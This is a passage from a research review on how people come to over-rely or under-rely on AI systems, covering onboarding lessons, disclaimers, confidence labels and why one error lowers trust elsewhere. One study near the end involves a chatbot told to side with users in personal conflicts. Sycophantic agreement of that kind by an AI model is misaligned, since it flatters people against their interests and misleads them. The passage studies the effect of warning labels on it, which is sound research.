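People who had the full lesson used the AI on topics it handled well about as often as people who had no lesson. This is encouraging, but people without a lesson could read the AI's answer and judge whether it looked right, which would have helped them use good answers and reject bad ones. Everyone who took the test had a lesson, the AI's answers, or both, so the effect of the lesson alone is unknown.

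Comparing people who wrote accurate rules with people who didn't is fairer in one way, because neither group could see the AI's answers. Those with accurate rules handed questions to the AI at a rate 9 points lower when it was wrong and only 2 points lower when it was right. The ratio of the second drop to the first is about 0.25. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who wrote accurate rules may also have been more careful or more skilled at the task, and each group had only 25 people.

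The simpler lesson gives more reason for concern. People who had it used the AI 13 points less often on its good topics than people who had the full lesson, but only 7 points less often on its bad topics. They barely distinguished between good and bad topics, and only 14 of the 50 had written accurate rules. A lesson that shows failures without making the pattern clear may leave people warier of the AI in general, but this experiment lacked a suitable comparison group, so it can't show that the simpler lesson lowered anyone's reliance.

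Mozannar and colleagues also tested two topics that the full lesson had left out. On these, people who had the lesson handed over 47% of questions to the AI, compared with 43% for people who had no lesson. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points with the lesson to a rise of about 21. The result also may not apply to topics where people had learned that the AI was good.

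Across all questions, people who had the full lesson scored 58.2 and people who had no lesson scored 57.6, so neither group did clearly better. The taught group still relied on the AI too much. Even people who had written accurate rules and could see them on the screen handed the AI nearly half of the questions it always got wrong.

### Rules for traffic lights and quiz questions

Mozannar and other colleagues later automated the writing of the rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, a program searched for groups of cases in which people's habits with the AI made them less accurate. The habit could be using the AI too much or too little, so the lessons did not have to concentrate on the AI's failures. A language model then described each group in words. Each lesson gave people a practice case with feedback, the description of its group, how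 accurate the AI and people were on that group, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

In the traffic-light experiment, people who had these lessons were right on 82.6% of images, compared with 77.2% for people who had none. They also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often (on 25.5% of images versus 16.5%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. The study didn't report reliance separately for images where the AI was strong and where it was weak. But if the lessons had reduced use of the AI where it was strong, use would have had to rise even more where it was weak to produce the overall increase. That seems unlikely after lessons about when to ignore the AI.

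The rise in reliance can't explain much of the gain in accuracy. The AI was right on 79.0% of images and people working alone on 78.5%, so giving the AI an extra 9% of images at random would have raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. People must have become better at choosing when to use the AI or at spotting traffic lights themselves.

It isn't clear that knowledge of the AI's failure regions was responsible. Another group, which practiced with feedback but received no descriptions of where the AI was strong or weak, reached 80.4% accuracy and pressed the button on 24.4% of images. The 2.2-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were also too vague to be much use. One covered city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather, and another covered city streets and highways with varying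 weather and traffic.

This experiment's comparisons between groups could also miss a loss of trust, because everyone, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card that gave the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image. If that card made people distrust the AI in general, it would have done so in every group.

In a test from the same paper, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on subjects that included marketing, anatomy and mathematics. The researchers picked five subjects on which the model was much better than its average, five on which it was much worse, and four in between. A general loss of trust would have greatly reduced people's accuracy, because the model was right on 73% of questions and people alone on only 53%.

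The lessons made almost no difference. People pressed the button to use the model's answer on 40.0% of questions without lessons and 40.6% with them, and their accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Counting button presses misses a lot of the reliance in this experiment. If people had answered the remaining 60% of questions with only their usual skill, they would have been right about 61% of the time overall, so many of them must have entered the model's answer by hand or learned from its explanation.

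Accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether people had stopped using the model. The data are consistent with a fall in accuracy of up to about 5 points after the lessons, compared with the 22 points that the model's help added. That rules out a collapse of trust but not a moderate loss. The researchers think the lessons added little because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already alerted people to some of its mistakes.

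Recommendations without lessons seem to have worked less well. People who saw only an instruction to use or ignore the model, with a description of the type of question, were right 69.8% of the time, 5 points less than people who had no such help. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.10). The group with only recommendations pressed the button less often, on 34% of questions. People who had lessons before seeing the recommendations were right 73.7% of the time.

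### When a lesson changes what people think of themselves

A lesson with practice questions also teaches people about their own ability. This can affect their use of an AI for every kind of case, because they compare its accuracy with their own. A ranger who learns in training that they identify animals better than they thought may stop using the classifier by day, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

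He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found signs of such an effect among 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help. Their tutorial gave people the correct answers, explained why their own choices had been wrong, and showed that the AI's advice could be mistaken. People who had overrated their performance relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards. People who had underrated it relied on the AI less appropriately and got more questions wrong. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the second group learned how well they had done and came to think they were better than the AI.

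Some of this contrast could arise without any tutorial. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky and tend to do worse the next time, while those who score lower than they expected tend to improve. The fairest test of the tutorial would therefore compare these people with untaught people who misjudged themselves in the same way. The AI in this study also had no failure region that people could learn, so the fall in appropriate reliance, like the one in the fake-review lesson, can't be divided into a part inside such a region and a part outside it.

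Other studies show that short lessons can help people with the cases where a model fails. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin gave people a brief session on how a model's accuracy can differ between kinds of data. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju report that the session reduced overreliance on the model for data unlike its training data. Mozannar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which seven handpicked examples helped people detect a model's failures on questions about images. Neither account covers how much people used the model on the cases it handled well, which is where spillover would appear.

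### What teaching changed inside and outside the failure region

None of these experiments provides a trustworthy spillover ratio, because none recorded reliance both inside and outside the failure region for taught and untaught people working under the same conditions. Even a small loss of reliance outside that region could matter. In the fake-review task with notes, people alone were right about 56% of the time, while the AI was right 95% of the time on ordinary reviews and 30% of the time in the weak groups. By the break-even formula given earlier, the notes would have had no net benefit if reliance had fallen a third as much outside the weak groups as inside them.

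The first row of the table compares the same people before and after the lesson. The other rows compare people who had the lesson with people who had the AI but not the lesson.

| Study | What people learned | Change inside the failure region | Change outside it | Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Eight practice reviews, half with wrong verdicts | Not measured | Not measured | Fell from 67% to 63%, perhaps for other reasons |
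| Cabrera and colleagues, fake reviews | Notes on short and excited reviews | No significant change in accuracy | Accuracy about 7 points higher, not significant | No significant gain |
| Cabrera and colleagues, satellite images | Notes on four easily confused types of scene | No significant change in accuracy | Accuracy about 1 point higher, not significant | No significant gain |
| Cabrera and colleagues, birds | Notes on similar wrens and woodpeckers | Accuracy rose for woodpeckers only | No significant change in accuracy | No significant gain |
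| Mozannar and colleagues | Rules drawn from nine examples | Reliance 51%, against 39% for untaught people who saw the AI's answers | Reliance 60%, against 61% for untaught people who saw the AI's answers | Score of 58.2, against 57.6 |
| *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, traffic lights | Rules with practice and feedback | Not measured | Not measured; overall use rose by 9 points | 82.6%, against 77.2% |
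| *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, quiz questions | Rules about subjects, with practice and feedback | Not measured | Not measured; overall use did not change | 74.4%, against 75.0% |

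## Do general warnings make users reject correct answers?

A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", may sometimes make people reject correct answers, but the larger experiments on language models have not clearly shown this. In one, a warning lowered people's belief in false answers without changing their belief in true ones. The clearest rise in rejected correct answers comes from a study of only 36 students, 19 of whom read a longer text about ChatGPT's limits.

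### What a general warning can change

A general warning, unlike a lesson about where the AI fails, gives people no reason to doubt some cases more than others. Suppose the ranger's classifier carries a notice that it can make mistakes. The ranger's reliance should then fall equally for night and daylight photographs, which is a spillover ratio of 1. If the ranger used to accept 90% of the classifier's answers and now accepts 70%, team accuracy drops from 79% to 77%. Relying less on the AI across all cases improves team accuracy only when the AI is less accurate than the person on average.

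The notice can still help if it prompts the ranger to check the classifier's answers. Let h be the share of wrong answers that the ranger rejects after checking, and f the share of right answers. The ranger labels the rejected photographs alone and gets 70% of them right, whether or not the classifier did. Each wrong answer rejected then adds 0.7 correct labels on average, and each right answer rejected loses 0.3. Because the classifier is wrong on 20% of photographs, checking every answer changes its accuracy by

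(0.2 × 0.7)h − (0.8 × 0.3)f = 0.14h − 0.24f

Checking therefore improves accuracy only if the ranger rejects wrong answers more than 1.7 times as often as right ones. A ranger who rejects 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones gains about two points. If the ranger rejects 30% of the right ones, the gain disappears. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the ranger would have to reject wrong answers more than eight times as often as right ones. So a warning that helps people use a mediocre AI could make them less accurate with a very good one.

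In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between a warning's effects on whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they act on it. They conclude from a review of experiments that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. Nearly all the experiments measured whether people acted on an answer, but few measured doubt or checking. So when a warning makes no difference, it is hard to know whether people ignored it or checked the answer and missed the mistake.

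### A disclaimer on a language model's advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how a disclaimer affected people's reliance on good and bad advice separately. In the experiment, 400 people answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half the advice was good and half was bad. For a quarter of participants, the advice came with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know enough about their situation.

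The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's answer.

| What counted as following the advice | Helpful advice, no disclaimer | Helpful advice, disclaimer | Unhelpful advice, no disclaimer | Unhelpful advice, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions: switching to the model's answer | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
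| Jars: moving at all towards the model's estimate | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Jars: moving more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Jars: moving almost all the way | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the law questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. The ratio of how often they followed helpful advice to how often they followed unhelpful advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The evidence is weak because this was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of that ratio. The tests also appear to be one-sided, since the published p-value is 0.5 where two rates are equal, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. With only about 60 answers involving helpful advice in each group, the true change in how often people followed it could be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 22.

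The jar results look more like a general fall in reliance. Where the disclaimer made people less willing to move most or all of the way to the model's estimate, their willingness fell about three-quarters as much for helpful advice as for unhelpful advice. But the falls for helpful advice were not statistically significant.

The results may differ between the tasks because the law advice was easier to check. A law question contains everything needed to test an argument, whereas many of the beans were hidden. But people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people without it, so any extra checking must have been quick.

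The disclaimer did not significantly change accuracy in either task. People working alone got only 36% of the law questions right, so many of those who switched to a wrong answer were replacing another wrong answer.

### Belief in true and false answers

A larger experiment gives better evidence that a general warning need not reduce belief in correct answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They asked 419 people to judge 18 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to general-knowledge questions. Six answers were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. In one case, the true answer gave a color as white, the subtle version said it was pale violet, and the obvious one said it was neon green, a secret kept by the world's space agencies. About half the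 participants saw a warning with every answer that it might be inaccurate.

| Kind of answer | Average accuracy rating without the warning (1 to 5) | Average accuracy rating with the warning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning significantly lowered ratings of subtly false and obviously false answers, but not of true ones. The published statistics imply that ratings of true answers fell by at most 0.08 points, about half the fall for subtly false answers and a third of the fall for obviously false ones. The experiment therefore rules out that the warning reduced belief in all answers equally.

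People in this experiment could already tell the three kinds of answer apart without a warning, so they had the skill needed to benefit from extra caution. Nahar and colleagues note that greater motivation can't help people who lack the ability or knowledge to detect errors. An AI's ordinary mistakes may be harder to spot than these invented ones. Even with the warning, participants recognized only 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate.

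The experiment also measured belief rather than reliance. People could like, dislike or share each answer, which was the closest the experiment came to measuring behavior. The warning led them to dislike false answers more often but had no detectable effect on how often they liked or shared answers of any kind.

Unlike this experiment, research on false news has found that general warnings can reduce belief in accurate information. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Nahar and colleagues cite a later study by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news. These findings are a poor guide to how much a warning about an AI would reduce belief in its correct answers. A reader who doubts a headline can withhold belief, but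 someone using an AI for a task still needs an answer and has to weigh the AI's against their own. News stories also come from many sources and often concern politics, on which readers already have opinions, whereas the AI experiment used general-knowledge questions and left out polarizing topics.

### Medical students and school students

Some warnings have no detectable effect on whether people follow advice. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three patient descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing that the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

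This result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. If students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning, the confidence interval is consistent with a rate between about 8% and 32% with the warning. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. Students may also have already known what the warning said. The experimenters made every case ambiguous, so the study can't show whether the advice students rejected was good or bad.

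*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) did separate good advice from bad, and its result is the most worrying. Estonian school students solved eight math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of mistakes. Another 17 students read only a short introduction.

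Students who read the longer text rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group. They also accepted fewer of the wrong ones, 49% compared with 56%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the text did more harm than good, because it reduced reliance by 18 points where ChatGPT was right and only 7 where it was wrong. But with so few students, the true size of the 18-point drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points.

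The procedure may also have exaggerated how many students distrusted correct answers. Students had to accept or decline ChatGPT's recommendation before solving the puzzle themselves. If they declined, the experimenters removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. So a student who declined in order to work through the puzzle counted as rejecting the advice, even if they would have agreed with ChatGPT. The longer text could have encouraged students to check answers themselves, which would be sensible in ordinary use.

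People can check an AI's answers more easily when it gives sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which clickable sources made them rely more on a language model's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both.

### When an AI reports low confidence

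Unlike a general warning, a confidence label can differ from one answer to the next. If an AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the label helps people decide which answers to reject. But when an AI gives a correct answer with low confidence, people may reject it and keep their own wrong answer.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. After answering alone, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles, was misleading on seven and was medium on the other five.

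For people who started out wrong and received correct advice, the experimenters compared the odds of staying wrong with the odds of ending up right. The ratio was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence, 1.44 at medium confidence and 5.96 at low confidence. People therefore tended to accept correct advice when the AI expressed high confidence and to reject it when the AI expressed medium or low confidence. Part of the difference may come from the puzzles, because each puzzle had the same confidence label for every participant.

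Whether people should reject low-confidence advice depends on their own chance of being right. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. For someone at that level, an answer that is 40% likely to be right is usually worth taking, even though it deserves a low-confidence label.

Bo and colleagues tested a related approach by highlighting the words the language model was least certain of. On the law questions, people followed unhelpful advice less often with the highlights (38% versus 56%), but they also followed helpful advice less often (52% versus 66%). Only the first difference was statistically significant. On the jar task, the share of people who moved almost all the way to a helpful estimate fell from 47% to 30% with the highlights, a statistically significant drop.

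The highlights also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Highlighted words don't reliably indicate which answers are wrong, because a model can be uncertain about how to word a correct answer. People who don't know this may read a page of highlights as a general warning.

### Disclosing an AI's accuracy and data quality

Developers can also disclose how good an AI is. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each of 30 decisions, people could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AIs to answer for them. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Some participants had no information about the AIs, and others saw each one's accuracy in earlier tests. These accuracy figures were misleading for a third of the poor AIs, which had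 scored well in the tests.

The accuracy figures had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better AIs. When three of the ten AIs were poor, people who saw the figures got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. When six were poor, they got about 0.8 more right, and when nine were poor, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A general warning could improve results without reducing AI use only if people could tell good AIs from bad ones by themselves.

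Another 30 people saw both the AIs' accuracy and the quality of their training data, which together were enough to tell the one good AI from the nine poor ones. They delegated more often than people with no information and got about three more decisions right out of every ten. Even so, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good AI.

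Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. Seeing so many poor AIs could have added to the distrust, but the experiment can't show this because nobody received full information about a pool with fewer poor AIs. People in the irrigation experiment also underused an AI that was accurate on both crops, so much of this underreliance may have causes other than learning about failures.

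### How people describe their loss of trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open questions about ChatGPT and similar systems. Among those who used such systems, 49% reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

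Some people seem to have lost trust in AI answers of every kind during the survey itself, after seeing a single example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Others reported adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

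Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context and do not cause blanket mistrust. The percentages can't establish this, because they describe trust overall. A person who reported a significant loss of trust might distrust either ChatGPT's citations alone or everything it produces.

Such reports are also weak evidence about behavior. People had to remember how much they used to trust ChatGPT, because nobody had asked them earlier. About a third either had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, so some may have been guessing how one would affect them. Even an accurate report of lost trust doesn't show what the person did next, and the participant who wondered about giving up ChatGPT may have used it again the next day.

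In one experiment, another kind of warning lowered trust in an AI without clearly changing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some banners added that this could harm relationships. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations compared with no banner. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

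The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance, although the fall was not statistically significant. The evidence is clearer for their willingness to repair the relationship, which hardly changed with either banner. But that was also a rating, and the experiment did not track whether they apologized.

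## Why does an error in one area change expectations in others?

One explanation is that people expect an AI to find the same things hard that a person would, so a mistake on an easy case makes them expect mistakes on harder ones too. Researchers call this human projection. It clearly affects what people believe about an AI, but experiments have had conflicting results on whether it affects how much they use it. Another explanation is salience, or how much something stands out. People may remember an error more than a correct answer, and it may lower their whole impression of the AI. Salience helps to explain how much trust falls, but not why it also falls for cases where the AI made no errors.

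### What an easy mistake suggests about ability

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) begins with how people judge one another. In its "ability model", each person has a single level of ability in a subject such as mathematics, and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, because capable people rarely fail easy tasks. Similarly, success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

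The ranger could reason about a classifier in this way. Suppose the ranger thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong classifier would correctly label 99% of elephants in clear view and 70% of half-hidden antelopes, and a weak one 90% and 40%. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the ranger sees | Probability that the classifier is strong | Expected accuracy on clear elephants | Expected accuracy on half-hidden antelopes |
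|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 95% | 55% |
| An elephant labeled wrongly | 9% | 91% | 43% |
| An antelope labeled wrongly | 33% | 93% | 50% |
| An elephant labeled correctly | 52% | 95% | 56% |
| An antelope labeled correctly | 64% | 96% | 59% |

If the AI mislabels an elephant, the ranger expects it to do worse on antelopes than if it had mislabeled an antelope. An error on an antelope hardly changes the ranger's expectations for elephants. If people think this way, distrust should spread mainly from easy cases, like elephants, to hard ones, like antelopes.

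This reasoning works for people, and designers of school tests use similar models to score students. Human projection is the further step of assuming that difficulty for an AI resembles difficulty for people. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

λ measures how much a person projects human difficulty onto the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (judging it entirely by human standards). The formula describes someone who starts by guessing that tasks are as hard for the AI as for humans, then adjusts that guess using unreliable impressions of what is hard for the AI. The less reliable the impressions, the closer λ should be to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error, since it may be the best a user with little information can do. Projection misleads people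 when an AI's weaknesses differ from theirs. For example, if the classifier mislabels elephants only because few appeared in its training photographs, those mistakes are poor evidence of how well it labels antelopes.

### Predicting which problems ChatGPT would solve

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how difficult they were for humans. It failed about a fifth of the easiest problems and about the same share of the hardest.

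The researchers then had participants try a set of problems. After each one, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving it, and another 222 estimated a randomly chosen person's chance. From the easiest problems to the hardest, estimates fell from about 90% to 65% for ChatGPT and from about 85% to 30% for a person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was well calibrated overall, but participants wrongly expected it to do better on easy problems than on hard ones.

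The decline may have been shallower for ChatGPT because people thought it was better at mathematics than most people, rather than because they only partly projected human difficulty onto it. Among the most optimistic tenth of the participants who judged people, Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope as for ChatGPT.

Next, participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. Failures lowered the estimates more when the other problem was easy. For ChatGPT, the published results imply that a typical failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a typical failure on a hard one, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 points. For a person, the difference was about 11 points. A success on a hard problem raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success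 on an easy one.

The failures are better evidence for projection than the successes, although the successes had a larger effect. People were always predicting a hard problem, so they may have learned more from a hard success simply because the two problems were alike. Similarity would also make a hard failure lower expectations more than an easy one, but the easy failure lowered them more. That is difficult to explain without something like the ability model. Still, 5 points is a modest effect, and the experiment covered only mathematics, so it shows distrust spreading from easy to hard problems within one subject.

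### Why people might use an AI for everything or nothing

Projection could do more harm over time, because people's choices determine which results they see. Suppose the ranger fully projects human difficulty onto the classifier. The ranger is right on 70% of photographs both by day and at night, and so expects the classifier to be equally accurate at both times. If the ranger uses it only by day, it gets 90% right, and the ranger concludes that it is also better than a person at night. If the ranger uses it only at night, it gets 40% right, and the ranger concludes that it is also worse than a person by day. In both cases, the ranger stops dividing the work with the classifier.

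Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. They call a choice an equilibrium if its results give the user no reason to change it. Under full projection, using an AI for only one of two tasks is never an equilibrium, even when it would give the best results. Using it for neither task is always an equilibrium, because someone who has stopped using an AI sees no results that could change their mind. Using it for both can also be an equilibrium if the AI does well enough overall. The ranger who hands over every photograph sees the classifier get 80% right and keeps using it. But if night photographs were common enough to bring that figure below 70%, the ranger would stop using it even for daytime photographs.

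People are less extreme than the theorem assumes. In another experiment, 59 participants spent 60 rounds choosing whether an AI with a human name or a random person should solve a mathematics problem, and saw after each round whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both grade-school and high-school problems, while the human solvers were right 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school ones. In their final decision, 55% of participants made the best choice, using the AI only for high-school problems. Another 34% used it for both kinds, but fewer did so when the AI seemed less human-like.

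More than half of the participants therefore ended up dividing the work in a way that full projection rules out. The experiment tested only one side of the theory, because the researchers chose success rates that would tempt people to use the AI too much. The results don't show how often projection leads people to abandon an AI that is good at part of the work.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

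An experiment with a real chatbot provides better evidence about lost trust. The chatbot, Dewey, answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org by finding the closest match among answers that people have already checked. When it fails, it typically gives sound advice on the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where to install one or which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

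Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real AI failures. In each pair, users had asked the same question and other parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but one mistake seemed much more reasonable for a human to make. The experimenters then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two failures. About half saw the more reasonable failures, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

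| | More reasonable failures | Less reasonable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

People's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy on a random parenting question fell 80% further after the less reasonable failures than after the more reasonable ones. Two strange answers thus lowered expectations about parenting questions in general and made people less likely to choose the chatbot. The difference in later use is less certain because it is based on about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

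Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people judged the chatbot, Dewey, as they would judge a person, who would have to be badly confused to answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food. They point out that most of Dewey's answers are useful, so the strange mistakes were a poor guide to its quality. But people may also have given absurd answers more weight simply because they are more striking than near misses. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also can't show how much the more reasonable failures reduced trust, because no group saw only good answers.

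### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis and colleagues found much less evidence of projection in people's bids to use the study's diagram tool. They had predicted that errors on simple diagrams would lower bids more than errors on complex ones, because errors on simple diagrams would make the tool seem less predictable, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

This result conflicts with the mathematics experiment less than it appears to. A successful diagram earned a participant 50 cents, so if their estimate of the tool's chance of success fell by 5 points, they should have bid 2.5 cents less. Anthis and colleagues' data are consistent with a difference of up to 3 or 4 cents, so they rule out a large extra drop in confidence after easy mistakes, but not the modest one that Dreyfuss and Raux found.

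The errors may also have affected beliefs and bids differently. On a questionnaire about how much AI helps them, people who saw errors on simple diagrams became more pessimistic than people who saw errors on complex ones (one-sided p = 0.036). Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but this finding came from an exploratory search through dozens of comparisons. If it holds up, projection may be strongest in people who know least about AI, as one would expect from the formula for λ.

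Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity to explain the small difference in bids. Alignment is how well the pattern of an AI's strengths and weaknesses matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is of that pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, but people know exactly what it can do and use it without hesitation. An unexpected pattern takes longer to learn, but it may do no further harm once people have learned it.

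The diagram experiment made both patterns easy to see. Participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so the errors were grouped near the beginning or the end. People who saw errors on simple diagrams could have concluded that the tool was odd but predictable. This is a conjecture, because Anthis and colleagues didn't measure how clearly participants understood the pattern. It implies that a striking error should make people trust the AI less, while an obvious pattern should help them limit their distrust to the cases that fit it.

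### Which subjects people connect

The ability model describes how people generalize within a subject but doesn't specify which tasks they count as one subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate.

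For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore searched for pairs that did change people's estimates, and trained a program to predict them from the wording. The program predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy won't change expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see abilities in some subjects, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely related than abilities in others, such as mathematics and literature.

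The predictions also fit the idea that failures on easy questions affect expectations more. People were unlikely to change their expectations for a difficult chemistry question after a model correctly answered a basic question about color, but were more likely to after it got the color question wrong. Across 10,000 random pairs, the program predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary use, because the program learned mostly from pairs that the researchers had picked as likely to change expectations.

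Wrong answers may also affect expectations across more tasks than right answers do. Vafa and colleagues tested whether knowing that two questions belonged to the same task, or to different ones, helped predict when people would change their minds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.68 after right answers but only 0.56 after wrong ones. This suggests that people applied what they learned from a right answer mostly to the same task, but were readier to apply what they learned from a wrong answer to other tasks. The finding is tentative because the test used only 492 pairs, chosen from the extremes. The scores also count any change of mind, however small, so they can't be used to calculate a spillover ratio.

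Generalizing from one subject to another can lead people to rely on an AI too much as well as too little. In one example, a model correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

### Do errors really count for more than successes?

Researchers who track trust from moment to moment often find that it is easier to lose than to gain. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people pick which of two pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose alone, saw the aid's suggestion, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

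| Person's first choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

In Yang and colleagues' study, a wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. This would happen even if people gave every answer equal weight, though Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that failures have a stronger influence. Suppose someone expects the aid to be right 75% of the time. A right answer counts as 100%, 25 points better than expected, and a wrong one as 0%, 75 points worse. With equal weights, the wrong answer should move the estimate three times as far. Participants' average trust at the end was between 57 and 82, depending on the aid's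 reliability, so a ratio of about three is unsurprising.

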